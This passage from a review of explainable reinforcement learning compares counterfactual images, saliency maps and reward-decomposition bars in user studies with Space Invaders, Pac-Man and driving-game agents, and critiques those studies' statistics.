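3. To get a counterfactual image, the program gives the generator the same 16 numbers with different probabilities.

Simply setting the new action's probability to 100% could produce an odd picture, because the agent may never be that certain. The program instead starts from w, a compressed copy of the activity in the agent's last hidden layer, and searches for a nearby point w* that minimises

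‖w* − w‖² + ln(1 − π(w*, a′)),

where π(w*, a′) is the probability of the new action a′. The first term keeps the change small, and the second falls as a′ becomes more likely. Raising the probability from 10% to 90% lowers the second term by about 2.2, so it is worthwhile only if the first term rises by less than that. Nothing in this procedure checks that the agent would really choose a′ if it saw the finished picture.

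Huber and colleagues use a simpler method. They sort recorded screens by the action the agent chose and train StarGAN, an image-translation network, to turn a screen from one group into one from another. Similar networks turn horses in photographs into zebras. The training penalises pictures that don't look like the game or don't seem to belong to the new action's group. It also requires that translating a screen to the new action and back restores the original, which discourages unnecessary changes.

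### Finding the agent that couldn't see its own ship

Olson and colleagues trained two Space Invaders agents with nearly equal average scores. They gave one a flaw by masking its own ship, so that it couldn't see its position. They had tried other flaws first, but some were too obvious. For example, an agent that couldn't see half of the screen played only in the other half.

The researchers recruited 60 people who were not experts in machine learning. Participants played the game for five minutes and watched each agent play. They knew that one agent had a faulty sensor, and they had to say which one it was and whether it was blind to the aliens, the bullets, the ship or the barriers. They then studied 20 screens, ten for each agent. Each screen appeared next to a changed version and a picture highlighting the differences. For each screen, participants marked the objects they thought the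 agent paid attention to. Finally, they saw a chart of these answers and answered the first two questions again.

Half the participants saw counterfactual images as the changed screens, and the other half saw real frames. For each screen, the program searched 25 million recorded frames for the closest match in which the agent had acted differently.

| What participants had seen | Chose the flawed agent | Chose the normal agent | Couldn't tell | Also named the flaw |
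|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1: videos only | 17 | 10 | 3 | 0 |
| Group 1: with counterfactual images | 27 | 2 | 1 | 18 |
| Group 2: videos only | 19 | 9 | 2 | 0 |
| Group 2: with real frames | 14 | 9 | 7 | 5 |

One group finished with 27 correct answers and the other with 14, a difference that would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times. Both groups had a second chance to answer and saw a chart of their own judgements, so the second chance and the chart can't explain the difference. The hint-pixel survey had no comparison group of this kind.

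The real frames may have made people worse at the task, although the drop from 19 to 14 is not significant (p = 0.14). The paper's text contradicts its own table by saying that these frames significantly helped people choose the flawed agent. Even with 25 million frames to choose from, the closest match often differed from the original in many ways. In one example, the flawed agent's ship had moved, which hid the flaw. Keeping changes to the picture small seems to have mattered more for this task than using frames from the real game.

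The highlights looked much like saliency maps, though no group saw actual saliency maps. The researchers blurred the difference between the original and changed screens and laid it over the original in colour, copying the style of Greydanus and colleagues. When people who saw counterfactual images were asked what they had relied on, 34% said "mostly highlights", the most common answer. Nobody saw the highlights alone, so the study can't show how much the changed screens added.

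The flaw also suited this kind of display. The ship never moved in the flawed agent's counterfactual images, so participants could find the flaw by noticing which object was never highlighted. A blur map might have worked equally well, because blurring a ship that the agent can't see should barely affect the agent's output.

### Counterfactual images of three Pac-Man agents

Huber and colleagues gave people the harder task of working out what each agent was trying to do. One Pac-Man agent learned from the normal game score, which rewards eating blue ghosts most. A second earned rewards only for eating power pills, and a third for each step it survived. Participants saw five still screens from each agent's play, chosen by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV. In two of the three groups, a slider under each screen gradually turned it into a counterfactual image. Participants then selected up to two objects they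 thought mattered most to the agent. They earned a point if they chose the right object and no wrong ones, but choosing Pac-Man didn't count either way.

| Explanation | People | Images that produced the intended action | Average score (maximum 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | – | 0.80 |
| Olson and colleagues' method | 28 | 20–28% | 1.18 |
| StarGAN method | 23 | 46–59% | 1.65 |

The StarGAN images doubled the average score (p = 0.001). However, the researchers excluded people who had not looked at any counterfactual images for any agent, a rule that couldn't apply to the control group. Of the 30 people recruited for each group, the StarGAN group lost seven and the control group lost none. Careless participants may therefore have stayed in the control group. But even if all seven had scored zero, the StarGAN group would have averaged 1.27, still more than the control group, so the exclusions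 can't explain the whole gain.

The older method's result is harder to interpret. Huber and colleagues had predicted that its images would mislead people, because most of the images didn't make the agent act as intended. Scores rose instead, although a two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.09. If the improvement is real, the images may have helped by drawing attention to ghosts or pills, even when they explained the agent's decision incorrectly. An explanation can help people without being faithful, as Jacovi and Goldberg's imagined system did.

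Neither kind of image significantly improved people's ability to choose an agent for a particular purpose. Participants chose which of two agents should play for them, first to score more points and then to survive longer. Huber and colleagues suggest that people wrongly assumed a longer-lived agent would score more. The agent trained to survive lasted about 6,490 steps on average and scored 944 points, while the agent trained on the game score lasted 708 steps and scored 2,036. Someone could understand both strategies and still choose the wrong agent if they didn't know how many points blue ghosts are worth.

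People were also less satisfied with the images than with no explanation. Average satisfaction was 3.77 out of 5 without images and 3.20 with the older method's images (p = 0.004). For the StarGAN images, the researchers tested only whether satisfaction was higher than in the control group and found p = 0.996. Testing whether it was lower would therefore give a p-value of about 0.004. Some participants complained about visual artefacts.

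### Reward bars with selected moments

In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon, Huber and colleagues replaced the saliency maps from the earlier Pac-Man study with reward bars. They kept its four-group design, so participants saw either random or selected moments, with or without the bars. After screening, the Pac-Man experiment had 159 participants and the driving-game experiment had 127.

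The driving agents earned different rewards for speeding up, changing lanes and keeping to the right-hand lane. The Pac-Man agents valued normal pills, power pills and blue ghosts differently. Participants compared two kinds of reward at a time and said which the agent preferred, or whether it was indifferent.

Reward bars significantly improved the answers in both games, whether the moments were random or selected. In the driving game, people who saw selected moments with bars did better than people who saw random moments without bars (p = 0.014) or selected moments without bars (p = 0.018). In Pac-Man, both p-values were below 0.001. Selecting the moments helped only in Pac-Man, and only when there were no bars (p = 0.002).

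Combining bars with selected moments may have helped, however, when an agent's preferences were close together. One driving agent earned 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes. Its preference was identified by 55% of people with bars and selected moments, compared with 44% of those with bars and random moments. Without bars, the figures were 26% for selected moments and 18% for random ones. For the Pac-Man agent that slightly preferred blue ghosts to normal pills, people with bars were right 31% of the time with selected moments and 20% with random ones. Both figures are below the 33% expected from guessing among the three possible answers.

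### What the contrast with saliency maps suggests

The bars helped in both of these studies, while saliency maps made little clear difference in the earlier Pac-Man study. Septon and colleagues conclude that the bars outperformed the maps, and that this supports building explanations into an agent rather than adding them after training. The results are consistent with that, but the difference could have other causes.

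The questions favoured reward bars, because participants had to say which rewards an agent preferred and the bars showed how much of each reward it expected. In Pac-Man, the researchers based the correct answers partly on the agents' Q-values, which the bars display. A participant could therefore do well by reading the chart without understanding much about how the agent played. Septon and colleagues acknowledge that the task may have been particularly suited to bars.

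The format also changed. People with reward bars saw still images, while everyone else saw short videos. The earlier study overlaid its saliency maps on moving video, which some viewers found hard to follow. Still images may have given people more time to study the bars, but they also removed the movement that can reveal an agent's goal.

Huber and colleagues try to compare all three kinds of explanation by the share of the maximum score that people achieved, which was 37% with saliency maps, 50% with counterfactual images and 60% with reward bars. The 50% doesn't match their own average of 1.65 out of 3, which is 55%. More importantly, the three studies used different questions, so a higher percentage could mean the test was easier.

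A fairer comparison is between each explanation and the control group in its own study. In the saliency study, adding maps to selected moments raised the average score from 36% to 37% of the maximum. In the counterfactual study, adding StarGAN images raised it from 27% to 55%. This is moderately good evidence that the StarGAN images help people more than the saliency maps do in working out which objects matter to a Pac-Man agent, but differences in the agents, scoring and format could still account for some of the gap.

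### Pictures of the wrong cause

Generated images can contain errors that a viewer could mistake for part of the explanation. Olson and colleagues asked 30 people to rate Space Invaders screens from 1 (completely fake) to 6 (completely real). Real screens averaged 4.97 and counterfactual images averaged 4.00. Small objects such as bullets sometimes disappeared from the generated images, and one Seaquest image contained two submarines, which never happened in the training data.

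A realistic image can also be misleading. The StarGAN method learns only from screens and the actions the agent took in response. The two imaginary Pong agents rely mainly on different objects but play identically while the opponent follows the ball, so their training data would be the same, and so would the generated images. These images would probably show the ball and the opponent's paddle moving together, as they do in the game. An accurate saliency map could at least show one object more brightly than the other. A picture could distinguish the agents only if it showed the paddle and the ball far apart, and such screens would be rare in the generator's training data.

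Testing people fairly on counterfactual images is also hard. Gyevnar and Towers point out that if the question is what would have to change for the agent to act differently, the explanation will often contain the answer. The chess maps had the same problem, since a good hint could be mistaken for a good explanation.

Reward bars avoid errors in drawing, but the agent has to estimate each kind of reward separately, and most existing agents estimate only the total. Explaining one of those agents with reward bars would require training a new one, which might behave differently, although Septon and colleagues found that splitting the reward didn't harm learning in the driving game. The rewards also have to divide into parts that people understand, and a chess agent rewarded only for winning would have a single bar.

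*Explaining Agent Preferences & Behavior* shows the agent's chosen behaviour beside an alternative. This lets people see what the agent would do after taking a different action, which reward bars don't show. The paper's user studies compare the side-by-side displays with reward bars and with a combination of both.

### Other recent tests

The study by Towers and colleagues appears to be the only one from 2025 or 2026 to compare saliency maps directly with other explanations. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) tested whether explanations helped 70 people recognise why an agent had failed in a game about gathering ingredients and completing recipes, but its comparison group received no explanation.

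Counterfactual explanations don't always help. In *ACTER* (2024), participants saw car crashes in a driving simulation, with explanations based on changing the agent's earlier actions. The explanations didn't help non-experts diagnose or correct the failures. Participants had to follow a longer chain of events than they would with a single counterfactual image, which might explain the different result.

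*SAFE-RL* (2024) uses saliency maps to guide the changes in counterfactual images, and its images alter less of the screen than those of earlier methods. The paper included no user study, so it is unknown whether people find these images easier to use. Nobody appears to have tested whether it helps people to see how an agent's play changes when researchers alter its internal activations.
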